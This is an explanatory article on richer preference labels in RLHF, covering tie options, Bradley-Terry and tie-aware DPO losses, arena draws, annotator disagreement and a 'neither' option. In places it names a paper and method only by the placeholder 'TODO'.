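# Richer Preference Labels in RLHF: Extra Response Options, Explanations and Judgements of Longer Interactions

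## The side-by-side comparison and what it records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but can't easily turn into a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible. The method became famous with ChatGPT, and for a while people used "RLHF" to mean almost everything developers did to a language model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one part of that later training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

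In the usual comparison, a person, called the annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each comparison is called a preference query, and it is a forced choice if the annotator has to pick one of the two.

### Three steps

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first sample pairs of responses from it and ask annotators to choose between them. Some developers speed this up by asking annotators to rank several responses at once. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each full ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs.

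Second, they fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number as the response's score. Training adjusts the network until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

Third, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

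Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. When the researchers replaced the human with a program that knew the true score, comparisons still worked much better than scores on simulated robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

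Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot: "I move out next month. My landlord says he'll keep my deposit because of a carpet stain that was there when I moved in. What should I do?" Response A reads: "Send him your move-in photos and ask in writing for the full deposit. If he refuses, you can take him to small claims court." Response B reads: "Ask him for an itemised list of deductions and make him justify each one. Then skip your last month's rent, so you come out even whatever he does." B's first sentence gives useful advice that A lacks, but its second could put the tenant in breach of the lease. If an annotator picks A, the dataset gains one line that records the prompt, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

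### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the reward gap, the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the formula: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator misjudges it by some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these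 assumptions, 73% is the share of annotators who would pick A.

The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

With A ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the gap that minimises the total loss is ln(73/27), just under 1, so the split among annotators shows how far apart the responses are. But language-model datasets rarely contain such a split. Sun and colleagues point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison. With only one vote, for A, widening the gap always lowers the loss. In practice, the gap is limited mostly by the other pairs the same network has to fit, so its size is largely a guess from similar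 cases.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong about how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Even the closest fit can rank responses incorrectly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a case with three responses whose true order is A, B, C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. They prefer B to C 88% of the time because the flaw in C happens to be easy to spot next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores put B above A.

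It is less clear how often this happens with real annotators. Xing searched votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, for the inconsistencies it would cause and found more than chance would produce. But they worsen the fit of the best set of scores by only 0.0034 bits per vote, and pooling different prompts and voters could create them even if attention had no effect. Bradley-Terry looks like a decent approximation, at least for ranking whole models.

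### Only differences count

Add the same constant c to both scores. The new gap is (r(x,A) + c) − (r(x,B) + c), which is the old gap, so the predicted choice and the loss stay exactly as they were. Scores of 2 and 1 fit the tenant's query as well as scores of −7 and −8. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model does output some definite number, but comparisons between responses to one prompt give no reason to read a high number as "good" or to compare it with the score of an answer to another question. (Sun and colleagues make a case for comparing responses across prompts as well. That would tie the levels of different prompts together, though one overall constant would remain free.)

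In theory, a shift in the reward that depends only on the prompt does no harm in the third step of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift leaves the best language model unchanged too. The shift does matter when someone wants to know whether the better response is good enough to send.

Rafailov and colleagues also put the free constant to work. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They start from the goal of the third step, high reward minus a drift penalty of weight β, and solve it for the reward:

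$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to a response, and π_ref is the starting model's probability. The term with Z would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts B's reward from A's. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

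$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. DPO uses the same data as before, so anything the annotator had no way to express is still missing.

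### What one forced choice leaves out

In the tenant's case, the line "A chosen, B rejected" leaves at least six things open.

- The annotator may have found the two responses equally good and picked one because the form required it.
- Both may have been bad. Had A also advised skipping the rent, one of them would still have gone into the dataset as "chosen". Lambert makes the general point that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative on screen and needn't be correct.
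- A may have won narrowly or by a mile.
- Nobody knows the reason. It could be the legal risk in B, but it could also be that A sounded more polite.
- The fault sits in B's second sentence, while the rejection counts against the whole response, including the good advice about an itemised list.
- The annotator judged how the advice reads today. Whether the tenant got the deposit back, or a demand for unpaid rent, came later.

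A choice between two answers carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, and a choice among seven carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A choice reaches these limits only when every answer is equally likely. When annotators split 73 to 27, a two-way choice carries 0.84 bits on average, and it carries less if the outcome is more predictable.

However, more bits in the label need not mean more information about quality. Xing models the annotator's choice as σ(η + βΔ), where Δ is the gap the annotator would see after careful study, β is attention (unrelated to the β in DPO), and η is a habit such as favouring the first response. When β and η are both zero, the choice is a coin flip, so the label carries a full bit of information but none about the responses. An even split can therefore mean that two responses are close, or that they are far apart but the difference is hard to see. Annotators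 who know nothing about leases might split evenly over the tenant's query for the second reason. In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to establish which response is better grows with 1/β² when attention is low, so half the attention requires about four times as many labels. This weakens the case that a longer menu of answers will help by itself, because an annotator who has missed the rent problem will also miss it on a seven-point scale.

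### The 2017 query already had more options

Christiano and colleagues were training simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, so their annotators compared short video clips instead of text. Annotators could prefer the left clip or the right one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers told annotators to choose "tie" when the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. On the Atari tasks, they asked annotators to use "can't tell" sparingly.

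Each answer had its own route into training. The researchers stored a comparison as two weights, μ(1) and μ(2), which add up to 1, and used the loss

$$-\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1)$$

A clear preference put all the weight on the preferred clip, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. "Equal" put half on each clip. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two clips have the same score, and it rises to 0.81 when their scores differ by 1, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. The researchers left "can't tell" responses out of the database, so these had no effect on the scores. They also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, since people make some mistakes however far apart the scores are.

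These options covered only part of what a forced choice leaves out. One task was to balance a pendulum upright, and the instructions warned annotators to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen. The data therefore recorded two failures as "equal", just as it would two successes. The study also didn't compare results with and without the extra answers, so it doesn't show how much they helped. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark that ties were still quite informative to the reward model, provided they weren't too common. This remark was about the Atari runs in which a program replaced the human and reported indifference whenever both clips earned the same reward.

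Language models seem to need such options more. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, noted that its queries had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar. Many later datasets left the options out anyway. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from their choice. They answered on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so "forces a direction", as Lambert puts it in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

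Researchers discard other information after collecting it. An eight-point scale can record up to 3 bits per comparison, but the Anthropic team reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training its reward model. Lambert reports that almost everyone does the same. This is easier because the standard losses take one chosen and one rejected response, and handling a tie requires some change, such as the half weights of 2017. Yet annotators do choose ties when they can. Of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Xing started from, 31% were ties, and he too set them aside before fitting scores.

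## Letting annotators call a tie

An annotator calls a tie when they judge two responses equally good. Suppose the tenant's chatbot had paired Response A with a rewording of the same advice, which is to ask in writing for the whole deposit, attach the move-in photos, and go to small claims court if the landlord refuses. An annotator who has to pick one will choose more or less at random, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference.

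Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give a real example of a near-tie from Anthropic's dataset, in which a user wants help with a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Across ten reward models trained on this dataset, the average gap between the two replies' scores was 0.003.

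It is harder to say how common ties are. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counted them in some widely used datasets. In a public release of Chatbot Arena conversations, people voted 29.4% of the comparisons a tie. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, 17.0% of 383,000 pairs had identical scores. In a popular version of the dataset that labels one response in each pair as preferred, 12.1% of pairs had identical scores. For instance, two correct answers about the career of the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but one was labelled "rejected". The Chatbot Arena figure is the better guide to how often people see ties, since how often a model gives identical scores depends partly on how coarse its scale is.

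### Giving ties a probability

The Bradley-Terry model divides all the probability between "A is better" and "B is better", so a tie has probability zero. Statisticians extended the model to allow ties long before language models existed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind the two best-known extensions in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

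Rao and Kupper (1967) started from perception. A judge forms a noisy impression of the difference between two items and declares a tie if the impression falls below some threshold. Write Δ for the reward gap r(x,A) − r(x,B), and ln θ for the threshold. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + \theta\, e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma(\Delta - \ln\theta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta - \ln\theta) - \sigma(-\Delta - \ln\theta)$$

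The tie parameter θ is at least 1. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is a third when θ is 2, a half when θ is 3 and two thirds when θ is 5.

Davidson (1970) started from a rule about choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating B are e^Δ to 1, and Davidson wanted those odds to hold among the judges who do choose. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In the notation that Chen and colleagues use, this gives

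$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(x,A)}e^{r(x,B)}}}{D}, \qquad D = e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(x,A)}e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here the tie parameter is ν. At zero it gives Bradley-Terry again, and two equally good responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν).

In both models ties become rarer as the gap grows, and the curves look similar. The models differ in how they split the remaining votes between A and B. With a gap of 1, Davidson's model predicts that annotators who don't call a tie favour A by 2.72 to 1, the same ratio as in Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model with θ at 2 predicts 3.71 to 1, because the threshold turns a larger share of B's votes into ties than of A's. This difference determines whether developers can safely discard ties.

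### Forcing a choice between equals

Liu and colleagues asked what happens if people behave as the Rao-Kupper model describes but the form has no tie option. They assumed that annotators who would have called a tie pick one of the responses at random.

Take θ = 2 and a true gap of 1. Given the option, 57.6% of annotators would prefer A, 26.9% would call a tie and 15.5% would prefer B. Without the option, the ties divide evenly, so A gets 57.6 + 13.4 = 71.0% and B gets 29.0%. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes learns a gap of ln(71.0/29.0), or 0.90. For any gap, the fitted value is

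$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the fitted gap is too small. More data doesn't help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited number of votes. The error can't exceed ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5. Small gaps shrink by the largest percentage, which very close to zero is 11% when θ is 2 and 44% when θ is 5.

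The distortion doesn't change the order of the responses, since a positive gap stays positive and a larger true gap still gives a larger fitted one. It therefore doesn't affect someone who only wants to know which response is better, but it matters when a developer trades reward against something else. Suppose A is better by 1 but longer, and the developer subtracts 0.95 for the length. A should stay ahead by 0.05, but the fitted gap puts it behind by 0.05.

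Reward is most often traded off against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and a gap of 0.90 by about 7,900. Developers can undo most of this difference by lowering β, which they tune anyway. If every gap shrank by the same percentage, lowering β by that percentage would restore the original result exactly. With θ at 2 the shrinkage is nearly uniform, since a gap of 1 becomes 0.90 and a gap of 3 becomes 2.80. With θ at 5 they become 0.58 and 2.15, and no single β fixes both. So the bias is serious only if annotators see ties very often.

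Adding a tie button doesn't remove the bias by itself. According to *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), the usual convention is still the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which gives each tied response half the weight. This removes the noise of random picks, but random picks average out to the same half weights, so the fitted gap is again 0.90.

Discarding ties has a different effect, and this one depends on which of the two tie models is used. The table gives the fitted gap for a true gap of 1, with both models set so that equally good responses tie a third of the time.

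| What happens to ties | If people follow Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) | If people follow Davidson (ν = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators have to choose, and do so at random | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Each response gets half the weight | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Developers discard the ties | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| The training loss uses the correct tie model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Discarding ties only wastes labels if Davidson was right, but if Rao and Kupper were right, it also exaggerates the gap by almost a third. Estimating the gap accurately therefore requires knowing how people decide to call a tie, as well as how often they do.

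Liu and colleagues tested their result in a simulation with a known reward. A model trained with the tie-aware loss estimated gaps more accurately than one trained on forced choices, but the average improvement was only 0.02 when θ was 2 and 0.035 when it was 10. They also tried to correct the bias in Anthropic's real dataset, which has no ties, by adding an offset to the DPO loss. With a model of only 160 million parameters, the share of test pairs ranked correctly rose from 53% to 60%. It's odd to credit this gain to correcting the bias, because the bias never changes which response ranks higher. The offset may instead have made a weak model train better. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected version won 56% of decisive comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 54% when Qwen2 was.

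### Training on ties

To use ties in DPO, one replaces the Bradley-Terry probability in its loss with one of the tie models. The Rao-Kupper version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \ln\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log P(\text{tie})$$

where Δ is now the gap that DPO computes from the probabilities of the trained model and the starting model. A clear preference gives the ordinary DPO loss with a threshold subtracted, so the model has to put the chosen response further ahead to reach the same loss. A tie gives a loss that is lowest when Δ is zero, just as half weights do.

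Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair, labelling the slightly higher-scoring one the winner. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarisation, they trained a model with DPO on human preferences and then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as tied.

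Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at almost every distance from the starting model. This supports many developers' practice of discarding ties. The Llama 3 team, for example, trained only on pairs in which annotators had called one response "better" or "significantly better". With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, the tied pairs no longer made the results worse. The best scores were about the same as those of ordinary DPO without the tied pairs, and the models reached them while staying closer to the starting model.

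The tie-aware models were also much better at recognising new ties. Chen and colleagues mixed clear and tied translation pairs in equal numbers and had each model sort them. At the lowest drift penalty, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs recognised 33% of the ties and 87% of the clear pairs, while the Rao-Kupper version recognised 72% of the ties and 75% of the clear pairs. Ordinary DPO's gaps on tied pairs averaged close to zero, but many were large. Their standard deviation was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper loss.

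With a suitable loss, ties can safely be kept in the training data, where they limit needless changes to the model, but they didn't raise the best score. The comparison also slightly favours the new losses, because ordinary DPO had to count each tied pair as a full win for one response. Counting it as half a win for each would have been simpler, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked as well. None of the ties came from annotators choosing a tie option.

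Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2, rather than human annotators, to judge whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. People call ties far more often in Chatbot Arena, so these models are poor substitutes for human annotators here. Because there were so few ties, they trained on smaller datasets with varying shares of them. Tie-aware DPO improved relative to ordinary DPO as the share of ties rose, and its lead was clearest when every pair was a tie.

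The win in that last case is less impressive than it sounds, because training on ties alone leaves the model unchanged. DPO begins with the trained model identical to the starting model, so every gap is zero, which is where the tie loss is lowest. The unchanged starting model therefore beat a model that had learned to prefer one of two equal responses in each of several hundred pairs.

The best evidence from ties called by humans comes from Guo and colleagues, whose method, TODO, is DPO with the Rao-Kupper loss. They trained Mistral-7B on Chatbot Arena votes and measured how often it correctly ranked pairs with a clear winner. The UltraFeedback rows count pairs with identical GPT-4 scores as ties.

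| Training data | Ordinary DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Human ties helped TODO, which can learn from them, but hurt ordinary DPO, which can't. GPT-4's ties hurt both, though in that dataset they replaced clear preferences, so the models also had fewer of those to learn from. Differences of one or two points from a single model are weak evidence. The result also depends on the threshold, ln θ. TODO reached 78.5% accuracy with ln θ at 0.1, but only 76.4% at 0.8, level with ordinary DPO, and training broke down at 1.2.

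A threshold of 0.1 implies that equally good responses tie only 5% of the time, which can't be right for a site where nearly three in ten votes are ties. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, and Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5 because it gave the best accuracy in their earlier test. In practice, the tie parameter is now tuned for good results and no longer describes the annotators' behaviour, which weakens any claim that these losses recover the true size of the gaps between responses.

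### The case for forced choice

HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), a dataset of human comparisons from Nvidia, deliberately omits the tie option on the grounds that annotators will choose "tie" when they could have found a difference with a little more effort. The worry is reasonable, since a tie is the easiest answer to defend and the hardest for a supervisor to check. The dataset's scale also makes the forced choice easier by letting annotators say that one response is only slightly better.

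The argument conflicts with the bias result on the assumption that people who would have called a tie pick at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who calls a tie still has a faint impression of the difference, so the pick need not be random. If a form with no tie option makes the judge follow this impression, A wins whenever the impression favours A at all, which happens with probability σ(Δ), as in the plain Bradley-Terry model. For a gap of 1, A wins 73.1% of the time and the fitted gap is exactly 1, with no bias.

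The fitted gap in the worked example depends on how the 26.9% of annotators who would have called a tie vote when forced to choose. If they split evenly, the gap is 0.90. If 58% of them pick A, it is 1.00, and the forced choice reveals a real preference that the tie button would have hidden. Researchers could measure this split by offering a tie button and then asking everyone who presses it to choose anyway. Liu and colleagues describe this two-stage query, but only as a step in their proof.

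The result from Chen and colleagues is some evidence against forcing annotators to choose. In their tied translation pairs, the labelled "winner" always had the higher BLEURT score, the same score they later used to judge the trained model. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO still hurt performance. Even a correct label can do harm if training treats a tiny difference as a clear win, as it does when each pair has only one vote.

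Annotators may also call ties out of laziness, but this is a weaker reason to force a choice than it appears. Suppose one annotator in five doesn't read the responses, and the others follow the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 1. If the form has a tie button, the lazy annotators press it. If it doesn't, they still don't read but click on a response at random, and the fitted gap drops to 0.78. With the button, a developer could discard the ties and get the correct gap of 1 from the remaining four fifths. A supervisor could also look for people who call a tie suspiciously often, whereas random clicks are hard to spot in a single annotator's record.

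Forced choice therefore probably works well for trained annotators who will read carefully either way and only need a push to commit. Less attentive annotators can use a tie option when they have no real preference, instead of picking a response arbitrarily. The option may also tempt some careful annotators to stop early, and the fence-sitting argument rests on an untested assumption about how many would.

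### What a draw in an arena means

All of this assumes that ties are related to closeness in quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, challenged that assumption with votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for search and images. These sites rate models much as chess federations rate players. A win raises a model's rating and lowers its opponent's, and a draw moves the two ratings towards each other.

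They went through about 160,000 battles in chronological order, of which 30 to 40% were draws. They predicted each outcome, including draws, from the ratings so far, and then updated the ratings. Skipping the update after draws improved predictions in all four rating systems they tried, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0%. For Elo, the chess system, accuracy on the search battles rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come from updating less often. The improvements are small, but one would expect ignoring draws to make predictions worse if draws were good evidence that two models are equally strong.

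Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score the queries in 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If a user asks for the capital of France, both models say Paris and the user calls it a draw, even if one model is much stronger overall. The difference between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were a little rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of battles with the largest differences.

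*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite, with more ties between closely matched models. Lee was studying how many votes it takes to show that one model is better than another, and looked at pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes between them. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among pairs where the better model won no more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575.

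The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, mainly because they cover different ranges of closeness. In Tang and colleagues' main dataset, the ratings correctly predicted the winner in only about 61% of decisive battles, so most contests were fairly even, with a typical rating gap near 0.45. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ at 2, widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a tie only from 33% to 32%. That change would be too small to notice in a chart, even if closeness alone determined ties. Lee's pairs were far more lopsided, with the better model winning 82% of the decisive votes in the median pair, and an effect of closeness is easier to see over that wider range.

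They also measured closeness differently. Lee used the head-to-head record of each pair, while Tang and colleagues used the difference between two overall ratings, which does not always reflect how two particular models compare. They probably counted different votes as ties too, because their overall tie rates were 11% and 30 to 40%. Chatbot Arena has a separate "both bad" vote, which a researcher can count as a tie or leave out.

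Tang and colleagues disagree with Lee about how much a single draw reveals about two models. Tang and colleagues have the better evidence, because they looked at individual battles. One draw reveals a lot about the query and very little about the models. Lee averaged over hundreds of votes, which cancels out the differences between queries and leaves a modest link between draws and how closely matched the models are. His results also fit the bias calculation, since margins shrank when he counted ties as half a vote for each side. Among the closest tenth of pairs, the lead over an even split fell from 13.3 to 10.5 percentage points or less, and the number of votes needed to detect it reliably rose from 186 to 300.

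Draws on easy queries mislead a leaderboard, which compares models, but they are correct labels for training a reward model, which compares two responses to the same prompt. If both responses to a question about the capital of France say "Paris", they are equally good. The training data could omit these draws without much loss, though, since a reward model gains little from learning that two near-identical answers deserve the same score.

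A reward model could learn more from ties between responses that differ, but these ties are also the hardest to interpret. An annotator may have weighed a clearer explanation against a more complete one and found that they balance, or may have missed something. In the tenant's case, someone who doesn't notice that skipping the rent breaches the lease could honestly call A and B a tie. A tie-aware loss would then raise the harmful advice's score towards that of the good advice. Rao and Kupper's threshold doesn't distinguish between differences too small to matter and differences too subtle for this particular judge. The 2017 form at least gave annotators a separate "can't tell" option.

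### One person's tie and a split between people

Evenly split votes can look like a tie even when no annotator called one. Suppose the tenant's chatbot offers Response A and a 400-word version with the same advice, a template letter and a summary of deposit law. Two annotators prefer the short answer and two prefer the long one, so none of them is indifferent. But if a tie counts as half a vote for each response, these four votes produce the same loss as four ties at every gap, and the best fit in both cases is a gap of zero.

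Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such splits in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference. They counted a pair as split if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found splits in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

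The researchers read samples of the split pairs and noted every likely cause of disagreement. Length came up more often than errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or minded less. Length was noted in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, compared with 14% and 24% for errors. Other common causes were formatting, taste in creative writing, and prompts that allowed more than one reading. For example, when a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt, and both are fair readings.

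Ordinary reward models handle agreed ties better than splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged scores and measured the gap between the response it favoured and the other one:

| Annotators' judgements | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Split | 1.22 |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The more strongly people disagreed about a pair, the more the model treated it as if one response were clearly preferred. Language models acting as judges did the same. On MultiPref pairs, a judge given a standard prompt named a winner in 73% of cases where people agreed on one, 43% where most people saw a tie, and 74% where people were split.

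A developer would want to act differently on splits and ties. Either of two tied responses will satisfy everyone, but when annotators split, either response will disappoint a good part of the users, and it might be better to ask the user which they want. A reward model that outputs one number can do little better than treat splits as ties. Zhang and colleagues say such a model should give split pairs equal scores, or at most a small gap. A tie-aware loss doesn't help separate the two, because it also ends up at a gap of zero for both.

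To distinguish agreed ties from split votes, Zhang and colleagues had the reward model predict a normal distribution of scores for each response. Each annotator's judgement is treated as a draw from the distribution of the difference between the two scores. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match the annotators' votes. The distribution of the difference should be narrow and centred on zero when all four annotators call a tie, and wide when two strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other.

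The method also uses the tie votes to measure how similar two responses are. Annotators tend to judge similar responses alike, so someone who is harsh on one will be harsh on the other. The researchers therefore used the share of ties to set the correlation between the two responses' scores during training.

On MultiPref, the new model picked the preferred response about 66% of the time, the same as a Bradley-Terry model, but was better at detecting disagreement between annotators. Given one pair that strongly split annotators and one other pair, it ranked the split pair as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for Bradley-Terry and 50% for guessing. On HelpSteer2, it did so 58% of the time, and a related model that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores did so 65% of the time. These rates are too low for deciding individual cases but may be high enough for choosing which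 pairs to send to more annotators. Observing a split requires several people to judge the same pair, whereas a tie button can record indifference with one annotator.

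## Letting annotators reject both responses or decline to compare

Suppose both responses to the tenant had advised skipping the last month's rent. They might deserve equal scores, but the chatbot shouldn't send either one. Some forms therefore let annotators reject both. The wording of this option matters because there are at least four reasons for refusing to pick a winner.

| Answer | What it describes | Example |
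|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | The responses | Both tell the tenant to skip the rent, though one also mentions the move-in photos |
| "Neither is valid" | The responses | One stops after four words and the other is about car rental deposits |
| "These can't be compared" | The relation between them | One plan recovers the whole deposit but angers a landlord whose reference the tenant needs; the other gives up half the deposit and keeps his goodwill |
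| "I'm not able to judge" | The annotator | The responses disagree about a legal deadline that the annotator doesn't know |

An annotator who says "both are bad" can often still rank the two responses, and here the one that mentions the photos is slightly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reserved "neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that naming a winner is pointless. Declining to compare gives no information about the responses, and a housing lawyer might find the same pair easy to judge.

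### A score for "neither"

An outside option such as "neither" lets annotators compare both responses with a standard of acceptability. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat it as a third candidate with its own score, r₀. They adapt the formula from the economist Daniel McFadden's model of how people choose among several options:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_0}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_0}}$$

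Let A score 1 and B score 0.

| Score of "neither" | Pick A | Pick B | Pick "neither" | A to B in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% to 27% |
| −2 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 73% to 27% |

A forced choice gives the same result in both rows, although two thirds of annotators reject both responses in the first row and hardly anyone does in the second.

With the same kind of training loss as before, a vote for A raises A's score and lowers B's, while a vote for "neither" lowers both. Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the loss, so Rho and Lee set "neither" to zero, which fixes the constant that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. A and B then score −1 and −2 in the first row, and 3 and 2 in the second. A positive score means that annotators shown only that response would accept it more often than not.

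Letting annotators reject both responses helps when a developer has a model write N responses and sends the user the one a reward model scores highest. If all of them are bad, the user gets the least bad one. On hard prompts, a larger N can make the chosen response worse, because each extra bad response is one more that the reward model might overrate.

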